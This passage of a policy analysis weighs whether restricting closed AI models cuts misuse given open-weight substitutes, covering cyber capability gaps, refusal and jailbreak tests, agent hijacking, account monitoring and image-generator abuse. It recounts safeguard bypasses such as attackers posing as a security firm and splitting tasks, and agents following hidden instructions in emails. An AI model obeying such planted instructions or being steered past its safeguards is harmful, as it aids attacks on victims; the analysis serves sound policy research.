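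The network attack shows that a weaker model can still cross a threshold, though less reliably. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 90% chance in 22. A model that succeeds seven times in ten reaches 90% in two tries. Attackers who can retry therefore get more from the open model than its success rate on a single attempt suggests. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and repeated failed break-ins on a real network would attract attention.

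Open models have already crossed other thresholds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Refusals on closed models can do little to stop a criminal who has $1,000 and can run GLM-5.3. Faster browser updates would do more, because they shorten the time in which the attack works.

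Progress at the frontier also comes in jumps. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest it had recorded, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it doesn't claim that open models will match them on the usual schedule. Restrictions may also slow developers who imitate frontier models. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's wide lag on exploits. If Chinese developers train their models partly on American models' answers, they can't use answers those models refuse to give. The gap could then be longest on the tasks that developers restrict, though nobody has demonstrated this.

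### How long a restriction binds

If a developer finishes a model in January but withholds it until October, and open-weight models trail by six months, an equally capable open model appears in July. Until then, the restriction limits attackers to weaker tools. From July to October, attackers can download the open model, so the restriction protects no one while still keeping legitimate customers from using the developer's model.

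In general, a restriction limits access to a capability only until the restriction ends or open models catch up, whichever comes first. The choice of gap estimate therefore matters a good deal to a developer planning a nine-month delay.

| Gap | Months the restriction binds | Months of cost without protection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 4 | 5 |
| 6 months (Epoch AI's stricter test) | 6 | 3 |
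| 8 months (CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 8 | 1 |

The example assumes that everyone moves to the open model as soon as it arrives. If a fifth of malicious users never do, the restriction still prevents their share of the harm in the last three months. Honest users also lose less from July, since they can download the same model. Those who can't, such as a company whose rules forbid Chinese software, lose the most. The example also assumes that withholding the model doesn't affect the gap. If competitors can't query a model, they can't distil it, and a six-month gap might grow to seven or eight months.

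Most restrictions loosen gradually, so a developer has to decide which limits to lift and when. At month six, it could open the model to general use and keep refusing only the tasks on which open models still fail. To do this, it would have to test each new open model on the restricted tasks themselves, since an average index could overstate or understate how well open models perform on them.

When only one company restricts access, its model's lead over competitors' public models matters as well as its lead over open models. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, so withholding Mythos Preview did little to limit this kind of hacking once GPT-5.5 was on public sale. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. CAISI ran both models with their external filters off, and the public version of GPT-5.5 would have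 blocked some of this work. Even so, withholding Mythos Preview did more to limit exploit writing than puzzle solving.

### Hardware, skill and price

These estimates compare models running on powerful hardware that a blocked user may not have. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a format that takes one byte per parameter, so the model's roughly 753 billion parameters need about 750 gigabytes of memory just to load. That requires six Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, while a gaming card usually holds 32 or less. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would fit on three H200s, so the hardware needed to run the best open cyber model fell by about half between June and August.

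People who want to run a model on their own computer have to wait for smaller models to catch up. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Setting up a large model on rented servers also takes time and skill. The table applies these delays to the nine-month restriction, with an assumed six-month gap and one month for setting up servers.

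| Blocked user's route | Effective gap | Months the restriction binds |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted open model | 6 months | 6 |
| Open model on rented servers | 7 months | 7 |
| Small model on a home computer | Up to 12 months | Up to 9 |

Hosted open models remove most of the delay because the user needs only an account. They are also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro 28 cents. Prices have continued to fall, and DeepSeek and MiniMax both announced cuts in the same week that Nvidia released new open models, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

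Low prices narrow the effective gap on tasks that a weaker model sometimes gets right, because an attacker can pay for many tries, but they don't help when the model can't do a necessary step at all. V4 Pro did not get as far into the simulated network as Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time.

### Whether developers will keep releasing strong open models

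The gap stays at a few months only if developers keep publishing the weights of strong models. If they all stopped, existing copies would still work, but the best open model would fall another month behind with every month of closed progress. A six-month gap would grow to eighteen months in a year, and no open model would catch up with a restricted model during a nine-month restriction.

Open-weight releases have continued so far, with some hesitation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks of safety work. Vetted security partners tested the model during that time. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* in DeepLearning.AI's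 newsletter. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, vet users of their strongest cyber models for as long as they offer them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art.

American policy has been stricter with closed models than with open ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk doesn't cover open models. Officials have also set aside, for now, the sanctions they discussed against Chinese makers of open models. That leaves developers to decide what to release. One critic quoted by The Next Web thinks they shouldn't release dangerous capabilities, because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week and defenders such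 as hospitals can't adapt that fast.

### What export controls and bans could do

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Before a model is published, the obvious chokepoint is the supply of chips. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Chip controls keep open models further behind frontier models without anyone having to find or delete published model files. They also encourage the use of substitutes, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

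After a model is published, the government could still bar American cloud companies from hosting it, which would lower d. But determined users would move to foreign hosts or their own servers, where American authorities would be even less likely to detect misuse, so r might rise for those users.

A ban on downloading or possessing the weights would be much harder to enforce. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. Law-abiding companies and security teams like Hugging Face's would comply, but criminals with a copy would have little reason to. Such a ban would therefore raise L, the burden on legitimate users, and have much less effect on harm.

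A ban limited to Chinese models would also leave American ones in circulation, including open models from Nvidia, Amazon and the startup Reflection. If Ergo was the best open model from outside China in December, Raschka's figures imply that even a perfectly enforced ban on Chinese weights would have lengthened the gap by only 84 days, from 93 to 177.

### Joint restriction

If every closed developer refuses the same requests, d, the share of blocked users who switch, falls because open models are the only substitute left. An agreement that also covered developers of open models would mostly affect r, the substitute's usefulness relative to the newest closed model. People could still switch to weights that are already public, but those models would stop improving. Suppose half the blocked users switch and r is 0.6, so 30% of the harm returns. If new releases ended and the old models became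 only a quarter as useful as the newest closed model, r would fall to 0.25 and 12.5% of the harm would return, even if just as many people switched.

Such an agreement is fragile because a single release can break it. If six developers could publish near-frontier weights, and each independently had a 30% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would publish is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. Persuading five of the six not to publish would reduce that to 30%, and only a commitment from all six would bring it to zero. Each developer that stays out of the agreement also gains customers from those that join.

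Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, and the Chinese government could halt their releases with a single order. The developers' decisions are therefore not fully independent, which could make joint restriction easier, or harder if the government sees open releases as an advantage.

Similar reasoning appears in the debate over slowing AI development. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead over China allows, because a longer pause would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian concludes that the fear of losing a race drives policy more than the measured gap does. A government driven by that fear may be reluctant to accept a joint restriction with China, even one that would keep dangerous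 abilities out of open models in both countries.

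## How safeguards and monitoring differ on the alternatives

The fourth step of the critics' argument is that blocked users do at least as much harm with the substitute as they did before, because its safeguards are weaker and nobody monitors it. Laboratories can test the safeguards directly, but the value of monitoring is harder to establish because most of the evidence comes from the companies that do it.

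### Tests of refusals

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When given overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's safety training), R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of them, while the American models responded to 8%. One of the American models, gpt-oss, was also open-weight, so the gap probably reflects how much work each developer puts into safety training as well as whether it publishes the weights.

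A gap of that size could greatly change the harm ratio, r. Suppose a substitute is 60% as useful as the restricted model whenever it answers. A displaced user would get about 56% of the original help if the substitute answers 94% of malicious requests, but about 5% if it answers 8%. The lower figure holds only for people who give up after a refusal, because anyone willing to look can download a modified version that refuses much less.

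Newer open models refuse plainly harmful requests more often. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. Its successor, GLM-5.3, refuses about as often as Anthropic's models when unmodified, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

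These refusals are often easy to get around. The research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards in *Security Stress Test* and found that the model refused every direct harmful request but was easily manipulated into complying. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple attacks usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which chose the attacks and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

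A model may also refuse a request that mentions a crime but do the same work when the request doesn't mention one. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench and counted how many messages, up to 300, it would complete before its safeguards stopped it. The model never refused. UK AISI and CAISI likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. GLM-5.3 refused none of the security firm Irregular's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Security teams do this kind of work too, but an attacker can get the same help by not mentioning the motive.

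Closed developers use filters and vetting outside the model. In its safeguard tests, CAISI left the American models' public filters on and ran GLM-5.2 without any, as someone running it privately would.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so the extra detail may be of little use to someone with harmful aims.

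The tests may already be out of date for some developers. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of models they released in the autumn. That makes those models less useful to attackers, even if they refuse requests no more often than before.

### Risks for honest users who switch

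Weak safeguards can also harm the person using the model. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its task. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

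GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the best of 31 public attacks for each model, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system that kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones.

This risk adds to L, the burden on legitimate users. If a refusal leads a company to move its agents to a model that is easier to hijack, criminals gain a target even if they never use AI themselves.

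Political censorship is another drawback for honest users, though it would not hinder someone who wants to write malware. In late 2025 CAISI measured how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. On average, it agreed about 26% of the time when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. The test measured agreement rather than refusal, but either can mislead a student or journalist. Running the model privately may not help, since Ticong notes that CAISI found similar patterns in DeepSeek models running on CAISI's own machines.

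### What companies find by watching accounts

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes the best-known case of misuse that a developer detected. A group that Anthropic called GTG-1002, and believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them. The operators told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

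Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers. Monitoring stopped the group where the model's refusals had not, but some break-ins had already succeeded. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical details, such as the attackers' server addresses, that would have let other defenders check its claims or search their own networks.

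If the group had used an open model instead, it would have had a weaker tool, but Anthropic could not have alerted the victims. CAISI's evaluation that same month found the largest gaps between American and DeepSeek models in cyber and software tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect that kind of activity and shared technical information with partners. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some involved in covert influence campaigns, scams and hacking.

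Neither company can say how many malicious users it missed. One case in OpenAI's June 2025 report suggests how hard detection can be. A Russian-speaking malware developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation to make one improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. OpenAI linked the accounts, but a more careful developer might have escaped notice.

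### What a developer can do with the knowledge

A ban is the most common response, but a banned user can move to another model, just as a user whose request was refused can. Other responses still work after the user has left.

| Response | What it can prevent | Does it still work if the attacker changes models? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the accounts | Further help from that service | Only as far as the substitute is worse |
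| Tighten the filters | Similar misuse by other people | Yes, against those who stay on the service |
| Warn the victims | Further damage to organisations already under attack | Yes |
| Share technical details with other companies | Attacks from the same servers or with the same malware | Yes, until the attacker replaces them |
| Tell the police | Crimes by someone they can identify and reach | Yes |

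The police can act only if the company decides to contact them. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user after its systems flagged the user's conversations about violence. Staff considered alerting the police, but the company concluded that the case did not meet its threshold. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The ban did not prevent the shooting, and the police might not have been able to either. State hackers are a different problem, because the police in the victims' countries can rarely arrest them.

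### The case for keeping misuse visible

Some critics of refusals argue that it is better to keep malicious users on a monitored service. They reason that a determined criminal will find some model, and that if it is a private copy, the developer learns nothing about the criminal's methods or targets. On a monitored service, the criminal may reveal enough for the developer to warn victims and improve its defences.

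The strength of this argument depends on q, the share of damage that monitoring would prevent. Suppose a developer catches half of its malicious users, after they have done 40% of the damage they would otherwise do. Then q is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If an unmonitored substitute is 80% as useful as the restricted model, then r, the damage a malicious user does with the substitute relative to the monitored model, is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. The restriction then backfires if nearly all malicious users move to the substitute.

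That calculation assumes that banned users stop. If 80% of them instead switch to the same substitute, 64% of the damage the bans would have prevented returns (0.8 × 0.8), q falls to about 0.11, and r falls to about 0.9. The restriction then no longer backfires, even with complete displacement. These figures are illustrative and leave out the benefits of warnings and arrests, which would raise q again. Critics who believe that blocked users simply move elsewhere should expect the same of banned users, which weakens the case for relying on monitoring and bans instead of refusals.

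Answering dangerous requests to monitor the person making them also means helping that person until someone notices. The delay may do little harm if the request is for a phishing email, but a single good answer to a request for help with a biological weapon could do damage that no later ban would undo. GTG-1002 broke into several organisations before Anthropic had finished tracing it.

A developer can refuse the most dangerous requests and still learn from the rest of an account's activity, since it can log the refused attempts and the user may stay. The Chinese hacking group that used Gemini several days a week kept coming back despite refusals. The argument for keeping users visible to developers is stronger against measures that remove people altogether, such as blocks on whole countries, and against filters so broad that people stop trying.

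Closer monitoring could also push away honest users who value privacy, as Zou's respondents did.

### Monitoring by hosts of open models

A company that hosts an open model could do most of what Anthropic did in September 2025, including linking suspicious accounts and warning victims, although critics sometimes treat every open model as unmonitored. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers and cautioned that the model might behave differently on Z.ai's service or another host's, especially in safeguard tests, since a host can add its own filters.

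Hosts differ in how much they monitor for abuse. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that offers both open and closed models, uses automated checks for abuse. Fireworks, a company that specialises in hosting open models, told customers in 2025 that by default it did not log or store what they sent to those models. That policy protects a hospital's data, but it also prevents the kind of review that could reveal an attack spread across many harmless-looking conversations. OpenRouter lets customers choose only hosts that keep no data. DeepSeek stores users' prompts on servers in China. Few companies that mainly host open models publish regular reports on the attackers they ban, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.

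Competition discourages companies that host open models from being strict. If one host refuses a customer, another may offer the same model, so the customer loses no capability by switching. A host that monitors carefully also pays for staff and loses customers who want privacy, while the benefits go mostly to people who aren't its customers. Rules that applied to all large hosts would remove that disadvantage, except against competitors in other countries.

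Users who run a model themselves are responsible for its safeguards and monitoring. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running GLM-5.2 themselves must manage their own logging, monitoring and access controls. A bank may do this well, but a criminal has no reason to. Someone who runs the model on rented servers still leaves payment records with the cloud company. The company doesn't normally see the prompts, but it can shut down a machine that is attacking others.

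Outsiders can still detect misuse of open models through its effects. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), attackers also breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions that autumn, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Such a tool can send its requests to DeepSeek, another host or a private copy of the model. If it uses a private copy, investigators have only what the attacker leaves on the victims' systems.

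### How much open-model use is hosted

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much use is hosted and how much is self-run, and one can't be worked out from OpenRouter's figures or Hugging Face's download counts. The House committee's investigators obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool. They found that American companies widely use Chinese open models but that much of that use is hard to track. Anyone can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

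The hardware an open model needs is a rough guide to whether anyone can monitor its use. Individuals and small firms will mostly use the largest models through a host, but small models run on a home computer, so much of their use is probably private. Hosts could therefore mainly detect misuse that needs a strong model, such as finding new software flaws. They would see little of the fraudulent messages and abusive text, which a small model can write.

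## Image generators: restricted services and Stable Diffusion

Image generators became small enough to run on a home computer in 2022, so they provide the longest record of a restricted service competing with an open-weight model that people could use in private.

### From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which generates images from text, in April 2022 and did not release its weights. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the company reported that it filtered explicit images out of the training data, blocked prompts with sexual content or celebrities' names, and checked the generated images. Users had to register, and OpenAI could suspend them. Researchers later got some explicit images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of specific people on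 a large scale.

Most people couldn't use DALL-E 2 at first because OpenAI kept a waiting list. On 20 July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced that the company would invite a million people from the list over the coming weeks. In August the startup Stability AI gave a rival model, Stable Diffusion, to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Stability AI released the weights publicly on 22 August. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted that the model ran on most recent consumer hardware.

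Stable Diffusion came with a licence and a filter for explicit images. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off, and Stability AI had no practical way to enforce the licence. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that the model was like DALL-E except that "they released the whole thing".

Stable Diffusion was released about four months after the closed model. ETCentric described the two as similar in function, though it quoted a comment that Stable Diffusion's results weren't yet perfectly convincing. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison from that summer, so the four months are the time between releases, not a measure of the difference in quality.

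OpenAI loosened its limits soon afterwards. By late September it had lifted its ban on editing real faces, as Dataconomy reported, and on 28 September it dropped the waiting list. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credited stronger filters and better detection of misuse. Competition may also have played a part, since Stable Diffusion had been public for five weeks, but OpenAI had begun to let more people in before Stable Diffusion's release.

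### Rules, price and control

DALL-E kept growing in autumn 2022. It had over 1.5 million users in late September. On 3 November, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported over 3 million users making more than 4 million images a day, twice as many images as five weeks earlier. Some users may still have left, with new ones more than replacing them.

People may have chosen Stable Diffusion for reasons other than OpenAI's rules. Once a user's free credits ran out, OpenAI charged $15 for 115 DALL-E requests, about 13 cents each, while Stable Diffusion was free to run on a suitable computer. Stable Diffusion also kept the user's pictures private and let programmers change how it worked.

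Later versions of Stable Diffusion make it easier to isolate the effect of content limits, because all of them were free and open. In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0, after filtering adult images out of its training data. Users complained on Reddit that it was poor at celebrities, artists' styles and explicit pictures. Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023 without explaining how it had treated explicit images, and Kamachee and colleagues infer that it had gone back to including them. They counted the customised versions of each model on Civitai, a site where users share image generators. The last column of the table is calculated from the ratios they report.

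| Model | Adult images in the training data | Custom models tagged as explicit | Other custom models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (2022) | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | About 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (2022) | Filtered | 186 | About 930 |
| SDXL (2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | About 28,000 |

This is the best evidence that content limits alone can make users choose a different image generator, but it is imperfect because people also made very few harmless custom models for version 2.x. If the filter had bothered only people who wanted explicit images, there should have been more harmless models. Version 2.x may have been worse in other ways, or the hobbyists who wanted explicit images may have built most of the tools that everyone else used.

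Kamachee and colleagues present Stable Diffusion 2.x as a success for filtered training data, since hardly anyone used it for explicit images. But people who wanted such images could keep using version 1.x. Filtering a new model prevents little misuse if an older, unfiltered one is good enough for the same purpose.

### Custom models of real people

Open weights also let users train a model to depict a particular person, which DALL-E 2 didn't offer. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, did this with three to five photographs. Users now mostly make small add-on files that change what a larger model draws. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that making one takes as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. They identified almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, nearly all on Civitai, with almost 15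 million downloads since November 2022. Of 2,000 that they examined closely, 96% depicted women, and many had labels indicating sexual use. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar total of 33,804 models of real people among 221,304 items on Civitai.

A customised open model could therefore be a better tool for making sexual images of a particular private person than DALL-E 2 would have been without its filters. The substitute's relative usefulness, c, could then exceed 1, and so could r. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) measured how much customisation adds by giving the same harmful prompts to 170 specialised models and 18 general ones. On prompts that matched their speciality, the specialised models averaged 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness and the general ones 3.07. The difference is modest, and another AI model did the scoring.

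OpenAI's filters probably weren't the main reason people moved to these models. Without the filters, DALL-E 2's customers could have altered a photograph but couldn't have trained the model on a classmate's face, so people who wanted to do that would have turned to Stable Diffusion anyway.

Stable Diffusion's training data made misuse easier. The first versions were trained on images from LAION-5B, a collection of links to billions of images on the web. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 3,000 suspected child abuse images in it, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. A model trained without explicit images needs further training before it can produce them well, which may deter beginners until someone else does that training and shares the resulting model.

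### Counts of AI-made child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed, began monitoring AI-generated ones in early 2023. Its first report, published that October, covered a single dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI images in a month. Analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. The IWF warned that offenders could download the software they needed and make images offline without being detected.

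Later counts cover everything the IWF's analysts assess in a year, so they aren't comparable with the first count. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (IWF, 2026) counts reports containing such material, and *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (The Star, 2026) gives the number of videos.

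| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 |
| AI images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos among them | 13 | 3,440 |
| Still images, by subtraction | About 7,000 | About 4,600 |

The whole increase came from video, while the number of still images fell by about a third. This doesn't necessarily mean offenders made fewer images. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* cautions that one creator may produce a large set showing the same child, so a few big collections can change a year's total. The IWF also counts only what it finds, so its figures exclude images that stay on an offender's computer.

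The rise in video followed improvements in open video models. Kamachee and colleagues found that a few of these models, above all Alibaba's Wan, accounted for most of the activity in online communities that make sexual AI video. The IWF's figures don't identify the model used for each video, so this is circumstantial evidence about which tools made the videos it counted.

Realistic AI material also accounted for only 491 of the 312,030 reports of child abuse images that the IWF confirmed in 2025, or less than 0.2%. However, Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65% of AI videos were in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other videos.

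These counts include both harm that open models added and harm that moved to them, so they don't show how much was displaced from DALL-E. Some of the offenders might have misused a hosted service if it had been unfiltered, but others may have started only because a free, private tool existed.

### Bans on sharing sites

Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025 under pressure from payment processors. It banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped users from earning money with depictions of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. A month later it banned all models of real people, which 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* described as a serious setback for people who make nonconsensual sexual images.

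Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one in seven of the models Hawkins and colleagues counted. Use probably fell by less than the number of models did, because people may have saved the popular ones and earlier downloaders kept their copies. Hugging Face's policy forbids such models, but some stayed up for nearly five months after the first removal requests.

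An archive site that publishes no content policy preserved many more. Across eight sites, Wang and colleagues counted 23,947 models whose makers advertised them for uses the sites generally ban or restrict, a broad category that includes copying cartoon characters. The largest jump came on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's new rules, when thousands of Civitai models appeared in the archive. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rules influenced where developers published. But developers kept uploading models of this kind to Civitai, with 451 new ones in April and 446 in May. The archive lists only copies from elsewhere, so a few archivists could have added the whole collection in a day.

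Deleting a model from one site therefore often leaves it available elsewhere. About 12% of the models in Wang and colleagues' count had been banned by their original host but were still available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask for sexual images of others. Of the sexual image models shared there, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

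The archive is vulnerable because it stores many of its files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files there to just 424 accounts. Hugging Face could close those accounts, which would make the models harder to find but wouldn't delete copies on people's computers. Britain plans to go further by making it a crime to possess, supply or modify a model designed to produce child abuse images, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*.

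Restrictions on websites that share the finished images have had similar trouble. In spring 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, and MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, closed a week later. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines whether activity then fell or moved elsewhere. It compares AI and deepfake sections on three other sites with a weighted mix of those sites' other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend before the events. Afterwards, one site had about 737 more deepfake posts a week than the comparison predicted, and 4chan's request board had about 3,294 more.

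Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved rather than fell. But users leaving MrDeepfakes probably don't explain the whole increase elsewhere. The site had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, so its former users are very unlikely to have produced an extra 737 a week on one site alone. AI tools were also improving quickly that year, which would have raised the number of deepfake posts but not posts in the other pornographic sections. The study is good evidence that the law and the closure didn't reduce activity on the surviving sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase.

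### Grok's image editor

By late 2025, people had been able to download unrestricted image generators for more than three years. If everyone who wanted sexual images of real people had already been using these generators, looser rules on a hosted service would have added little. On 29 December, the social network X added a feature for altering photographs with Grok. The Journal reported that people could write "remove her clothes" under someone's picture and Grok would post the result.

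The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had posted publicly, used AI to help classify the sample, and judged 65% of it to be sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

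These totals depend heavily on the definition used. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, which means many of the images were milder than the pornography made with custom models. The CCDH's estimate averages about 11,400 images an hour, more than the peak of 7,751 that Kamachee and colleagues cite, so the two figures must come from different definitions or samples.

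Even so, Grok's output was far larger than anything researchers had seen on a forum. Cui and colleagues found 24,105 sexual AI images and videos on the 4chan board over 41 days, or about 590 a day, while the CCDH estimated that Grok produced about 270,000 a day. The comparison is rough, because the 4chan material was more explicit and people who use open models mostly don't post what they make. But a large part of Grok's total probably came from people who would never have installed a model.

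How easy the tools were to use only partly explains the difference, because websites that digitally undress people in photographs for a small fee already existed. Many were built on open models, and 34 such services had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. Grok was also free at first, was already on X users' phones and posted its pictures publicly, so others could copy the idea. Elon Musk, who owns X, reposted pictures of himself in a bikini. Some of the volume was a fad, and people who join a fad are unlikely to look for a substitute when it ends.

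X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count from after the limits, so the episode shows how much misuse appeared when access became easy, but not how much stopped when X restricted it again.

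Cui and colleagues began collecting posts 13 days after the limits. Open models were the most common, with Stable Diffusion and SDXL accounting for 42% of the fully synthetic images they could trace and Wan for 66.5% of the videos. They had no data from before the limits, so they can't tell whether users had come from Grok. Most people asking for images lacked the skill to make them, so they posted a photograph, often of someone who wasn't famous, and waited for one of a small group of producers to respond. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a bounty system on Civitai that let users pay others for this kind of work.

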